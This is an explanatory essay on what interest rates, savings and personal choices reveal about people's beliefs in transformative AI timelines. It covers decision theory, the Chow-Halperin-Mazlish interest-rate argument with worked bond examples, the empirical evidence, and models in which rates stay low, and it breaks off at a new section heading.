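# What Interest Rates, Savings and Personal Choices Reveal About Believed AI Timelines

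## How a choice or a price can reveal a belief

People who follow artificial intelligence often name a date by which they expect it to transform the economy or end human life. The same people save for old age, take out mortgages and choose careers, and investors lend to governments for thirty years at a time. All of these decisions depend on what people expect of the future. Economists have tried to infer these expectations, mostly from the interest rates on government bonds. People in the AI field argue less formally about whether those who predict upheaval act as if they believed it. A *stated belief* is what a person says they expect, while a *revealed belief* is the expectation that a person's choices or a market's prices imply.

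A 35-year-old software engineer who thinks AI will probably transform the world within ten years might still pay 500 dollars a month into a pension that she plans to draw at 65. If she is right, by then she may be dead, or so rich that the pension hardly matters. Why would she keep paying in? The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) put a version of this question to its readers. A few people have stopped saving, including Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has not added to his retirement account in a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Whether the engineer's saving shows that she doesn't believe her own forecast depends on exactly what she expects.

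*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, or that causes human extinction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) also includes both good and terrible outcomes, defining it by a large and sustained effect on living standards, through either consumption or existential risk. A person's *AI timeline* is their probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives, and the timeline is *short* if most of that probability falls within about ten years. A short timeline can still leave some probability on later dates. One reply in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that someone with an 80 percent chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20 percent.

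How much it makes sense to save depends on what transformative AI does as well as when it arrives. In the *abundance scenario*, it makes most people far richer, so they have less need for savings. Elon Musk expects a version of this in which AI removes any limit on the supply of goods and services and makes money irrelevant (Fortune, 2026). *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* argues for a milder version, in which the average person eventually needs less money to be satisfied as goods become plentiful. In the *extinction scenario*, transformative AI kills everyone and savings are worthless. In the *displacement scenario*, savings matter more, because AI makes the economy much richer but wages fall and the owners of capital gain. A worker may then have to live mostly on her savings. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommends building up substantial savings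 for this reason.

The engineer may be saving because of her timeline, but she may also have ordinary financial motives. Jeff Kaufman's *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) lists several for Americans: growth in some accounts is tax-free, savers can withdraw money before retirement age in several ways, and the law protects roughly the first $1.5 million in bankruptcy. For someone with these options, the decision to contribute depends less on expecting a normal future than it appears to.

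### Reading beliefs from bets

Economists tend to infer what people want from what they choose, a method they call revealed preference. The idea of inferring beliefs the same way is about a century old. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) proposed measuring the strength of a belief by "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it." He rejected strength of feeling as a measure because people often feel nothing about the things they are surest of.

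His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees a man across the fields who could tell him. The surer the traveller is, the shorter the detour he will make to ask. If *f* is the trouble of the longest detour he would accept, and *v* is how much better it is for him to arrive at the right place than the wrong one, then his degree of belief that he is on the right road is 1 − *f*/*v*. If *f* is 1 and *v* is 4, his degree of belief is 75 percent. But an observer has to assume a value for *v* to work out the belief, and one who assumes 10 will infer 90 percent from the same detour.

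A bet seems to offer a way around this problem because the amounts at stake are stated. Someone who will stake 2 dollars to win 1, and will accept no worse odds, seems to give the proposition a probability of two-thirds. Ramsey thought the method fundamentally sound but inexact, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and because some people enjoy betting while others dislike it. He compared the difficulty to "separating two different co-operating forces." He noted that small stakes reduce the effect of differences in how much people value money, but that people then don't bother to think.

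Two later writers turned the idea into a formal theory. According to *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti could recover a person's probabilities from their bets, provided they valued every extra dollar equally. In 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage relaxed this requirement. He proved that if someone's choices satisfy a list of consistency conditions, an observer can describe that person as maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Savage allowed any attitude to risk, as long as it was the same in every *state*, meaning every way the world could turn out. This condition makes it difficult to infer beliefs about AI from people's choices.

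### Probability times the value of money

Suppose someone refuses to give up 100 dollars now for 200 dollars in ten years, but would accept 201. If we ignore inflation and plain impatience, the 200 dollars are worth 200 × *p* × *m* to her today, where *p* is the probability that she is alive to spend the money and *m* is how much a dollar will matter to her then compared with a dollar now. Since she would refuse 200 but accept 201, *p* × *m* is almost exactly one half.

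She may think there is a 50 percent chance of extinction and that money will matter to survivors as much as it does now (*p* = 0.5, *m* = 1). She may think extinction is impossible but expect a dollar to matter half as much (*p* = 1, *m* = 0.5), for example because she expects to be twice as rich. Or she may think there is a 20 percent chance of extinction and expect a dollar to matter five-eighths as much (*p* = 0.8, *m* = 0.625). An observer who sees only her refusal cannot tell which of these she believes, and further small offers over the same ten years would only measure the product of *p* and *m* again.

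Decision theorists call the general problem *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the value of money depends on which state of the world comes about. Their standard example, which Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage, is a Mr Smith whose wife needs a dangerous operation. In one of Baccelli's versions, he thinks success and failure are equally likely, but he will enjoy everything half as much if she dies. A dollar won by betting on success is therefore worth twice as much to him as a dollar won by betting on failure, and he bets accordingly. An observer who assumes that he values money equally in both cases will conclude that he thinks success has a two-thirds chance. In another version, nothing will matter to him if she dies, so he will bet nothing on failure, and the observer will conclude that he thinks failure is impossible.

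The economist Edi Karni has shown algebraically that choices alone cannot reveal a person's beliefs if the utility of an outcome can depend on the state of the world. We can start with any person's probabilities and utilities, multiply the probability of each state by a positive number that varies across states, divide the utility in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. A person with the new probabilities and utilities has different beliefs but makes exactly the same choices.

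Sometimes an observer can detect the problem from the choices themselves. Baccelli also describes a Mr Smith who would become more cautious as a widower, so that if his wife dies, the value of a prize to him rises only with the square root of its amount. He thinks she has a 50 percent chance of dying. With 100 dollars at stake, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10 percent chance and can happen only if she lives than bet on her death. With 9 dollars at stake, he would rather bet on her death. An observer who tried both stakes would see that something was wrong. In the two earlier versions, an observer could not detect this from Mr Smith's choices, because he satisfies all of Savage's conditions.

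Extinction is the hardest case because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will be dead. A person who thinks extinction likely and one who thinks it impossible will both decline to buy the ticket. Ramsey's method also fails here, because it assumes that an experimenter can find a world of any desired value in which the proposition is true, and no prize makes up for everyone being dead. Offering her a choice between 100 dollars now and 200 later works better, since she can spend the 100 before anything happens, but it reveals only the product.

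The economist Drèze showed that where people cannot influence which state comes about, their observable choices do not identify their probabilities, and he suggested using hypothetical preferences to separate the two factors. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares two formal systems for doing this. One depends on an auxiliary probability that the analyst picks arbitrarily, so it does not guarantee a unique answer. The other, which Karni first designed with David Schmeidler, does guarantee one, but Baccelli comments that it needs preferences that go beyond choices. In practice, the observer has to ask the person what she would choose under conditions she does not face, and people turned to bets partly to avoid asking such questions.

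An observer can still learn something about *p* by limiting *m*. If he is sure that a dollar will matter no more to her in ten years than it does today, then *p* must be at least one half, and she puts the probability of extinction at no more than 50 percent. That limit is reasonable if she expects abundance, but not if she expects displacement. If she expects to lose her wages and a dollar to matter twice as much, the same refusal is consistent with a 75 percent chance of extinction. An observer can therefore infer rather little from the engineer's pension contributions alone, since they fit either a low probability of early transformative AI or a high one combined with a fear of being poor when it comes.

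### What goes into a bond price

Markets offer far more data than individuals do, and the most useful asset for this purpose is the *bond*, a loan that investors can buy and sell. In the simplest kind, the borrower promises a single payment, say 100 dollars in ten years. The *yield* is the yearly return to someone who buys the bond today and holds it until the borrower repays. At a price of about 82 dollars, the yield is 2 percent a year. If the price drops to about 74 dollars, the yield rises to 3 percent. Price and yield move in opposite directions because the final payment is fixed.

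Inflation reduces what that payment can buy. The *real interest rate* is the interest rate minus expected inflation, and it measures the lender's expected gain in purchasing power. It can be negative. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in a 2023 essay on AI and interest rates, mention a 50-year British government bond that sold in 2021 at a real rate of −2.4 percent. At that rate, 100 pounds of purchasing power shrinks to about 30 over the fifty years. For most bonds, calculating the real rate requires estimating how much inflation investors expect, which is difficult to do well. *TIPS*, or Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, don't require that estimate. They are US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield is already a real interest rate, apart from some distortion from risk and from how easily investors can trade them.

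Economists look at government bonds rather than AI company shares because a bond's payment does not depend on how any company does. Its price changes with how much people value a fixed payment at a given date. Chow and colleagues argue that the prospect of either abundance or extinction should make people less eager to save and so push real interest rates up.

The problem of the two factors also applies to prices. In finance theory, the price of a safe bond is the probability-weighted average of the *discount factor* across future states. The discount factor is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given state. Andrews and Farboodi point out that it could be zero in two opposite cases, because after extinction nobody is left to value the payment, and in a world of unlimited plenty nobody needs it. Suppose investors would pay 80 dollars for a bond if neither could happen. The price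 would fall to 60 dollars if they saw a 25 percent chance of extinction, and also if they instead saw a 25 percent chance of unlimited plenty.

Andrews and Farboodi offer a partial check. When the chance of such a zero state rises, two assets that pay out on the same date lose value in the same proportion, so the ratio of their prices does not change. If the ratio does change, something other than that chance has caused it. The check does not show which of the two extremes investors have in mind.

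A market price also combines many people's beliefs. Chow and colleagues suggest thinking of it, crudely, as an average weighted by wealth. If one investor with $9 million puts the chance of early transformative AI at 10 percent, and another with $1 million puts it at 60 percent, the wealth-weighted average is 15 percent, compared with a plain average of 35 percent. A few thousand AI researchers with very short timelines would barely affect such a price unless they controlled a great deal of money.

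The second weight is the value of money in each state, and for AI it can matter more than the first. Suppose every investor believes that abundance has a 20 percent chance, and that a dollar will matter a tenth as much if it arrives. A ticket that pays one dollar only if abundance arrives will then sell for about 2.4 percent of the price of a certain dollar on the same date. Anyone who read that price as a probability would greatly underestimate the chance that investors give abundance. For states in which money is scarce, the price overstates the probability, which is also why people willingly pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

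### Believing in the technology and believing in growth

Stated timelines usually give the year in which an AI system will be able to do certain things. Saving decisions and bond prices depend on how much people expect to be able to spend, and when. Someone can expect a capable AI system soon without expecting it to change spending much. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra, known for her AI timeline forecasts, said that many people have stopped caring much whether artificial general intelligence arrives in the next few years, because they expect the next 25 or 50 years to go much like the last 25 or 50 either way. Cotra disagrees, and sees a good chance that by 2050 the world will be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers.

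A person of the first kind can name a very early date for human-level AI and still pay into a pension without contradicting herself. She may think that regulation or the time it takes to build factories will hold growth down, or that the gains will go to other people. Some economists have argued that widespread adoption of AI could even slow growth. According to Chow and colleagues, interest rates depend on whether consumption ends up high within the life of the bond. An AI system that can do every office job in 2030 affects a ten-year yield only to the extent that investors expect it to change their spending, or their survival, before the bond matures.

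Comparing a forecaster's date with a bond yield therefore requires an assumption about how quickly capability turns into consumption. Andrews and Farboodi judge whether the release of a new AI model was good or bad news about technical progress by using forecasts of when general AI will arrive from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. They then look separately at bond yields around the same dates, without assuming that faster AI progress must mean faster consumption growth.

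## Why expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published their argument as an online essay in January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. They later turned it into a working paper, which they were still revising in June 2026. The argument has six steps:

1. Transformative AI will either make people far richer or kill everyone.
2. People who expect to be far richer, or dead, have less reason to save and more reason to borrow.
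3. When enough people want to save less and borrow more, real interest rates rise.
4. Long-term real interest rates are low.
5. So investors, weighted by their wealth, do not expect transformative AI within the life of these bonds.
6. Bond prices usually reflect what the public knows, so transformative AI is probably not coming that soon.

When Chow and colleagues wrote the essay, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6 percent. It had averaged 0.7 percent over 2022 and had been below zero as recently as March of that year.

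The argument starts with two deliberately extreme outcomes. In an early version of their working paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) define the good outcome as world economic growth of more than 30 percent a year, which would double the economy in less than three years, and the bad one as human extinction. They call AI that produces the first outcome *aligned*, because it acts in line with human values, and AI that produces the second *unaligned*.

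### From saving to an interest rate

Suppose someone is deciding whether to lend one more dollar for a year. Lending it means consuming a little less today. The cost to her is u′(C₀), her *marginal utility*, which is the enjoyment she would get from one more dollar of consumption at today's level, C₀. Next year she gets back 1 + r dollars, each worth u′(C₁) to her at next year's level of consumption. She counts next year's enjoyment slightly less than today's, so she multiplies it by β, a number just below one. She also multiplies it by *s*, the probability that she will be alive. If the gain exceeds the cost, she lends more, and if it falls short, she lends less. She is content with what she is lending when

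u′(C₀) = β × *s* × (1 + r) × u′(C₁).

Economists call this the Euler equation. To get an interest rate from it, they need to know how quickly marginal utility falls as people get richer. The usual assumption is that u′(C) = 1/C^σ, where σ measures how strongly people dislike being poor in one period and rich in another. If σ is 1, a case known as *log utility*, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. Putting this into the equation and taking logarithms gives the Ramsey rule:

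r = ρ + σg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption and ρ is −ln(β*s*), which is roughly her impatience plus her yearly probability of dying. The real interest rate is therefore high if people are impatient, if they expect to die soon, or if they expect to be much richer. (The working paper uses σ for the inverse of this quantity, so there the rule reads r = ρ + g/σ.)

Abundance raises the real interest rate by increasing growth, g. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, increasing growth from 2 to 30 percent a year would raise the rate from 3 to 31 percent. Real rates never exceeded 5 percent in the data that Chow and colleagues use, which go back to 1985 for Britain.

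The risk of extinction raises the real interest rate through ρ. Suppose someone sees a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct in a year, and otherwise expects the same income as now. She would gladly borrow 10 dollars at zero interest, because she may never have to repay it. She would stop wanting to borrow only if she had to repay 20 dollars, an interest rate of 100 percent.

These examples explain why individuals would want to save less, but the third step is about the whole economy. If everyone expects to be rich or dead, everyone wants to spend more now. They can't all do so, because every borrower needs a lender and the goods available this year are limited. The interest rate therefore has to rise until people are willing to consume only what is available. How much it rises depends on σ, and economists disagree about its value. Studies usually put 1/σ between 0.2 and 2, so one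 more percentage point of expected growth could raise the real rate by 0.5 to 5 percentage points.

The result does not depend on treating the economy as a single immortal household. In the working paper, Chow and colleagues also consider models in which people cannot borrow freely and models in which each generation lives for only two periods. Limits on borrowing generally lower the real rate, because people save more to protect themselves, but in the standard version the rate still rises with growth at the same pace. There are exceptions. For example, if people cared only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, growth would not raise rates, but a risk of extinction still would.

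### A one-year loan with and without AI

The Ramsey rule assumes that people know how fast consumption will grow. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so a realistic bond price calculation must average the discount factor over several outcomes. With log utility, the discount factor in each outcome is β divided by one plus consumption growth, or zero if everyone is dead.

Suppose a bond pays 100 dollars in a year and β is 0.99. If transformative AI has no chance of arriving and consumption grows by 1.8 percent, the bond is worth 100 × 0.99/1.018, or 97.25 dollars. A buyer at that price earns 2.8 percent. Now suppose transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving during the year. If it arrives, there is an 85 percent chance that consumption grows by 30 percent and a 15 percent chance that everyone dies.

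| Outcome | Probability | Value today of 100 dollars in that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI, 1.8% growth | 90% | $97.25 |
| Abundance, 30% growth | 8.5% | $76.15 |
| Extinction | 1.5% | $0 |

The weighted average is 94.00 dollars, which means a yield of about 6.4 percent, so a one-in-ten chance of transformative AI has more than doubled the real interest rate.

Over a single year, the bond's yield depends heavily on which kind of AI people expect. It would be 5.1 percent if the whole 10 percent chance were of abundance, and about 14 percent if it were all of extinction. The extinction yield is higher because extinction makes the bond worthless immediately, while people who are better off after a year of 30 percent growth still have a use for 100 dollars.

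The example also shows that average growth alone does not determine the interest rate. In the version with no extinction, average growth is about 4.6 percent. Applying the Ramsey rule to that average would give a rate of 5.6 percent, but the true rate is 5.1 percent. It is lower because people value the bond's payment most in the outcomes where they are poorest, so those outcomes count for more in the bond's price.

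### A shortcut for long bonds

Most of the debate is about bonds that mature in ten to thirty years, for which the calculation is simpler because abundance also makes the bond almost worthless. If transformative AI arrives in year 10 of a 30-year bond and consumption then grows by 30 percent a year, consumption will be about 190 times as high when the bond matures as when the AI arrived. With log utility, the payment is worth less than a hundredth of what it would otherwise have been.

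So the bond is valuable mainly if transformative AI does not arrive before it matures. If the yearly probability of arrival is *p*, the chance of reaching year 30 without it is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The bond's price falls to about that fraction of what it would otherwise be, and spreading the fall over thirty years adds roughly *p* to the yield. If *p* is 3 percent, the price falls to about 40 percent, which should add about 3 percentage points to a 30-year real rate. The full calculation, with the same assumptions as in the one-year example, gives 2.8 points.

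Andrews and Farboodi derive a similar result. In their model, a small yearly chance of either extinction or unlimited plenty raises long-term yields almost one for one.

The shortcut works less well for shorter bonds. Under the same assumptions, a 3 percent yearly arrival probability adds about 2.2 percentage points to a 10-year yield and only 1 point to a one-year yield, because people have less time to grow rich before the bond matures. Investors who expected transformative AI with the same probability every year would therefore push up long-term rates more than short-term rates.

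### What timelines imply for a 30-year rate

Chow and colleagues used a model of this kind to calculate the real interest rate implied by published AI timelines. Their main case uses a smoothed version of Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast, which puts the yearly arrival probability at 2 percent until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052. The 15 percent chance of extinction is the median estimate of the Future Fund, a short-lived grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The other assumptions are the same as in the one-year example.

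Without any prospect of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8 percent at every horizon. With Cotra's timelines, the 30-year rate rises to 5.9 percent. The shortcut comes close to this, since Cotra's yearly probabilities average 3.3 percent over the thirty years. It also comes close for the other timelines they tried:

| Timeline | Average yearly arrival probability | Addition to the 30-year real rate in the model |
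|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.2% | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.3% | 3.1 points |
| 50% chance within ten years | 6.7% | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance within five years | 12.9% | 13.0 points |

Chow and colleagues then varied the share of transformative AI arrivals that end in extinction. Raising it from zero to 100 percent increased the predicted 30-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, because a 30-year bond loses nearly all its value to its holder whether AI brings abundance or extinction. The half-point difference comes from futures in which abundance arrives shortly before the bond matures, when people can still use the money. Someone very worried about extinction and someone very hopeful about AI should therefore expect almost the same long-term interest rate, provided they agree on when transformative AI will arrive.

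They also added a chance that the economy stops growing for good, which would make people save more. Even with a 20 percent chance of this by 2053, Cotra's timelines raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points.

Without AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8 percent, which is too high, since the actual 30-year rate was 1.6 percent. Economists have long known that simple models of this kind overstate real rates, and Chow and colleagues suggest looking at the difference AI makes instead of the level. That is reasonable, but it means nobody knows exactly what the rate would be if investors gave AI no thought. Rates also move a good deal for other reasons. The 30-year real rate rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Among movements of that size, an extra 13 points would be obvious, but the extra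 half point from a 10 percent chance by 2043 would be impossible to pick out.

The argument is therefore much stronger against very short timelines than against moderate ones. In *Basil Halperin*, an episode of Benzell and Fradkin's economics podcast, Halperin likewise called it a "sanity check", most of all on the shortest predictions, and declined to derive a probability from market rates.

### When AI is important but not transformative

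The shortcut works only if both outcomes are extreme. If advanced AI raised growth to 5 percent a year instead of 30, with everything else unchanged, a 3 percent yearly arrival probability would add only about 1.2 points to the 30-year rate, and the share of bad outcomes would matter again. The rate would be 3.8 percent if every arrival brought faster growth, and 6.0 percent if every arrival brought extinction.

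Seth Benzell, one of the podcast's hosts, had objected to the essay along these lines when it came out. He had been studying cases where AI automates perhaps 60 percent of jobs, or where a few people with scarce skills collect most of the gains, and he thought interest rates could stay low in both. He changed his mind when Halperin pointed out that the essay was about different cases. His co-host, Andrey Fradkin, was not persuaded. He found it hard to believe that investors would see the future as a coin toss between extinction and utopia, with nothing in between that might lead them to save more as a precaution.

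Halperin answered that he and his co-authors were responding to people who predicted exactly these two extremes and were moving very large sums of money based on those predictions. The argument works as a reply to them. It is less relevant to someone who expects AI to be as important as electricity, because that belief implies only a modest rise in growth over the life of a bond, which is compatible with low interest rates.

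### Whether real rates have followed growth

So far the argument is only theory. If it is right, real interest rates should be higher when people expect faster growth, and countries and periods with high real rates should have faster growth afterwards.

Chow and colleagues first compared real interest rates with later economic growth, using bonds whose payments rise with inflation from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. For each year, they plotted the real rate at a horizon of 10, 15 or 20 years against average growth over the same number of years. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth. Taken literally, the fitted line for ten-year bonds predicted American growth of 2.6 percent a year over the decade after 2022, based on a real rate of 1.6 percent at the end of that year, and British growth of 0.7 percent, based on a rate of −0.2 percent. They warn against taking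 the line so seriously, but neither figure looks like the growth expected from transformative AI.

These graphs contain less evidence than the number of points suggests. Two ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years, so they are almost the same observation. Up to 2022, the British data, which start in 1985, contain only three separate decades, and the American data, which start in 1999, contain two. The four economies also tend to speed up and slow down together. Over the same years their populations aged and grew more slowly, which could have lowered both growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems. They also compare interest rates with growth, both unadjusted for inflation, in 39 countries since 1954. This gives many more observations and again shows a positive relation, but they consider it weaker evidence because changes in inflation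 can swamp changes in real growth.

The working paper has a better test because it uses the growth people expect, which is what their saving decisions depend on, rather than the growth that later happens. Consensus Economics regularly asks professional forecasters to predict economic growth over the next ten years. Chow and colleagues compared these forecasts, from 89 countries over about thirty years, with ten-year real interest rates, after subtracting an estimate of each government's default risk.

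In data from inflation-linked bonds, each additional percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher, and expected growth accounted for 21 to 27 percent of the variation in rates. Few countries issue these bonds, so the sample has only about 400 observations. To cover more countries, Chow and colleagues also calculated real rates by subtracting forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. In this larger sample of up to 2,000 observations, each additional point of expected growth was associated with a real rate only about 0.2 points higher, and expected growth accounted for about 1 percent of the variation. They think errors in measuring inflation and default risk in poorer countries explain the difference, which may be right, but the clearest evidence for the link still comes from the smallest sample.

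They trust comparisons of changes more, because a country's rate may be mismeasured in the same way every year. When forecasters raised their growth expectations, real rates tended to rise too. This held from one survey to the next, over two years and over five years, and the effect averaged about half a point for each point of expected growth. Even over five years, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. Halperin has since given a higher figure for this effect, "something around one", in remarks that Sumner quotes in his newsletter.

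A 3 percent yearly probability that transformative AI arrives adds 2.4 percentage points to the yield on a 30-year bond if the slope, σ, is 0.5, and 2.8 points if it is 1. The difference is small because growth of 30 percent a year makes people so rich that the bond loses most of its value in either case.

A greater weakness is that the evidence mostly covers small changes in expected growth. To keep out unreliable data, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, though they report that the results mostly held when they included these cases. The surveys therefore show how interest rates respond when forecasters change their expectations by a few tenths of a point. Predicting how rates would respond if investors came to expect growth to jump by 28 points requires trusting the theory.

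Something else, such as an ageing population, could also lower both expected growth and interest rates, so a correlation between them does not show that one causes the other. In the 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues planned to address this by studying how real rates react to news of important patents, which raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates, but they had not finished that work. The December 2024 abstract, reprinted in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), claims that higher growth expectations do cause higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi, who cite the June 2026 version, describe its finding more cautiously, as a positive correlation.

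No comparable evidence exists for the effect of extinction risk, because nobody has a reliable record of how that risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues instead rely on studies of people who learn they will live longer or die sooner than they thought.

### Earlier studies that found little relation

Most earlier researchers did not find what the theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi list five studies, published between 2013 and 2024, that found a modest or even negative relation between growth and real interest rates. *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, one of the five, by Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West, measures how closely the American real rate has moved over the long run with the factors economists believe drive it. Another, by Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing, uses interest rates going back to 1311.

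Chow and colleagues think these studies measured real rates badly. Governments began issuing inflation-linked bonds only recently, so anyone studying earlier periods has to estimate what inflation people expected. Researchers usually do this by projecting past inflation forward. In September 2023, that method would have put expected American inflation at 3.7 percent, the rate over the previous year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent. An error of one percentage point is large when the real rate is only one or two percent. Old bonds also carried a serious risk of default. Schmelzing's estimates of real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect this is because lenders worried about not being repaid.

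Their other criticism concerns short-term rates. When a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, it slows the economy for a year or two, so high real rates coincide with low growth. Over ten years or more, prices and wages have time to adjust, and the effect of growth on rates should dominate. A study that mixes the two horizons may find no relation between growth and rates, even if both effects exist.

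These are good reasons to doubt the earlier results, but not to dismiss them. The researchers who used long histories accepted poor measurements to get centuries of data, including the industrial revolution, the closest precedent for what AI might do. Chow and colleagues have better measurements, but only from a few decades in which growth in rich countries hardly changed. They say they would most like to study the industrial revolution and the rise of the East Asian economies, if someone could find a credible measure of real interest rates for those periods.

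### Long timelines or a mispriced market

Chow and colleagues argue that if bond markets use public information well, low real rates are evidence that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, and strong evidence that it will not come within ten. People with short timelines should then lengthen them. If the market is wrong, long-term bonds are far too expensive, and people with short timelines could make a great deal of money by betting that rates will rise, or could borrow cheaply and spend the money now. They lean towards the first answer because they doubt that professional investors would leave so much money unclaimed, but they advise readers to treat it as one model among several.

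A third possibility is that the theory is wrong, and expecting transformative AI does not lead people to save less and so push rates up. Investors could then expect transformative AI soon, price their bonds correctly and still accept a real interest rate of 1.6 percent. The essay itself mentions the underlying problem, which the economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970. Nobody can test whether a market price is right without a theory of what the right price would be, so if the two disagree, either could be wrong.

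## Why interest rates might stay flat or fall even if investors expect transformative AI

The interest-rate argument depends on bond buyers becoming far richer if AI makes the economy far richer. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model in which many of them do not. In the model, AI automates most human labour and annual growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the interest rate on safe bonds falls to almost zero. The abstract of this 2026 paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. Other economists have found different reasons rates could stay low, and some have found reasons they could rise even more than Chow and colleagues predicted.

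### When the gains go to other people

Maresca's model contradicts the first step of the argument, that transformative AI makes people in general far richer or kills them. Its workers live on their wages and can save only in safe assets, not in shares or other risky investments. They expect AI to take their wages, so they save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", according to a passage of the paper quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. Their saving bids up the price of safe bonds, which lowers the yield. The *equity premium*, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, grows from 6 percent to more than 20. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even when Maresca assumes that companies adopt AI very quickly.

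The one-year bond from the earlier example shows how this can happen. It pays 100 dollars and is worth 97.25 dollars to someone who sees no chance of transformative AI. Suppose a worker and a shareholder both see a 10 percent chance that it arrives during the year. The worker expects it to halve her consumption, and the shareholder expects it to double hers. With log utility, the bond is worth 107.32 dollars to the worker and 92.47 dollars to the shareholder. So even though they hold the same belief about AI, the worker would accept a yield of −6.8 percent, while the shareholder would demand 8.1 percent.

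One reply is that shareholders have most of the money, so the price should end up close to what the bond is worth to them, since Chow and colleagues described a market price as roughly an average weighted by wealth. At any price above $92.47, the shareholder would gain by selling such bonds to the worker, which amounts to borrowing from her. If everyone could trade every kind of asset freely, these sales would continue until the safe rate reflected the growth of total consumption. With growth of 11 percent, the rate could then be close to zero only if the whole economy faced enormous risks.

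So the result depends on something that prevents these trades. Workers must be excluded from shares, and shareholders must be unable or unwilling to borrow as much as the workers want to lend. Shareholders might be unwilling because borrowing to buy shares makes their future riskier, and they may require a premium of more than 20 percent to do it. In that case, the reply about wealth fails, because a billion dollars in shares affects the price of bonds only to the extent that its owner will borrow against it.

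It works better outside the model. People too poor to own shares also have little money to put into bonds, and almost anyone with a brokerage account would notice a gap of 20 percentage points between the two. Maresca concludes only that economists should be cautious about reading long-term yields as a sign of what investors expect from AI.

### Saving out of fear

*Precautionary saving* is the extra saving people do because the future is uncertain. Workers may save more for this reason even if they can buy shares and think losing their wages is only a possibility. This challenges the second step of the argument. Someone who expects to be richer on average may still save more if she also fears being poor, because a dollar matters most to her in the outcomes where she has least.

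Adding this to the Ramsey rule gives

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²v

Here g is the mean and v the variance of log consumption growth, which the formula assumes is normally distributed. In normal times the last term hardly matters. If σ is 1 and growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a year, the term lowers the real rate by 0.02 points. To cancel a five-point rise in average growth, the standard deviation would have to reach 32 points, or 18 points if σ is 3.

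Economists who study AI consider risks of this kind. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimated that long-term growth would average about 7 percent a year, with a great deal of risk around that figure. If growth would otherwise have been 2 percent, the original Ramsey rule with σ at 1 predicts that the safe rate would rise by five points. The paper's model predicts a rise of half a point in the safe rate and about three points in the equity premium. The rise in the safe rate is so small partly because the model treats the dislike of risk separately from the wish to smooth consumption over time, and makes the dislike of risk stronger.

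Uncertainty about how much AI will raise growth cannot push the interest rate below where it would have been without AI. Suppose an investor thinks growth might be 2, 10 or 30 percent, and would have been 2 percent without AI. A future dollar matters no more to her in any of these cases than it would have without AI, so she will not pay more for a bond. Her uncertainty only makes the rate rise less. For the rate to fall, she must see a real chance of being poorer than she would have been without AI. Extinction doesn't count, because the bond would then be worth nothing to her.

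How large would that chance have to be? Suppose an investor with log utility thinks that transformative AI, if it arrives before her bond matures, will either make her ten times richer than she would otherwise have been or leave her with less. The bond is worth exactly as much to her as it would be without AI if she gives the bad outcome these probabilities:

| What she loses in the bad outcome | Probability at which AI leaves the bond's value unchanged |
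|---|---|
| A quarter of her consumption | 73% |
| Half | 47% |
| Four-fifths | 18% |

The figures do not depend on how likely she thinks transformative AI is. Someone who expects it within five years and someone who gives it a 1 percent chance would both price the bond as if AI did not exist. For people who could lose nearly everything, a fairly small fear of displacement is enough to completely hide their belief in a short timeline. Wealthy bondholders with diversified investments have less reason to expect such losses, though some may fear expropriation, war or a crash in all their assets.

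*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the asset manager PIMCO, lists precautionary saving as one way AI might lower real rates over the medium term, even if it eventually raises growth.

### Rich people who keep saving

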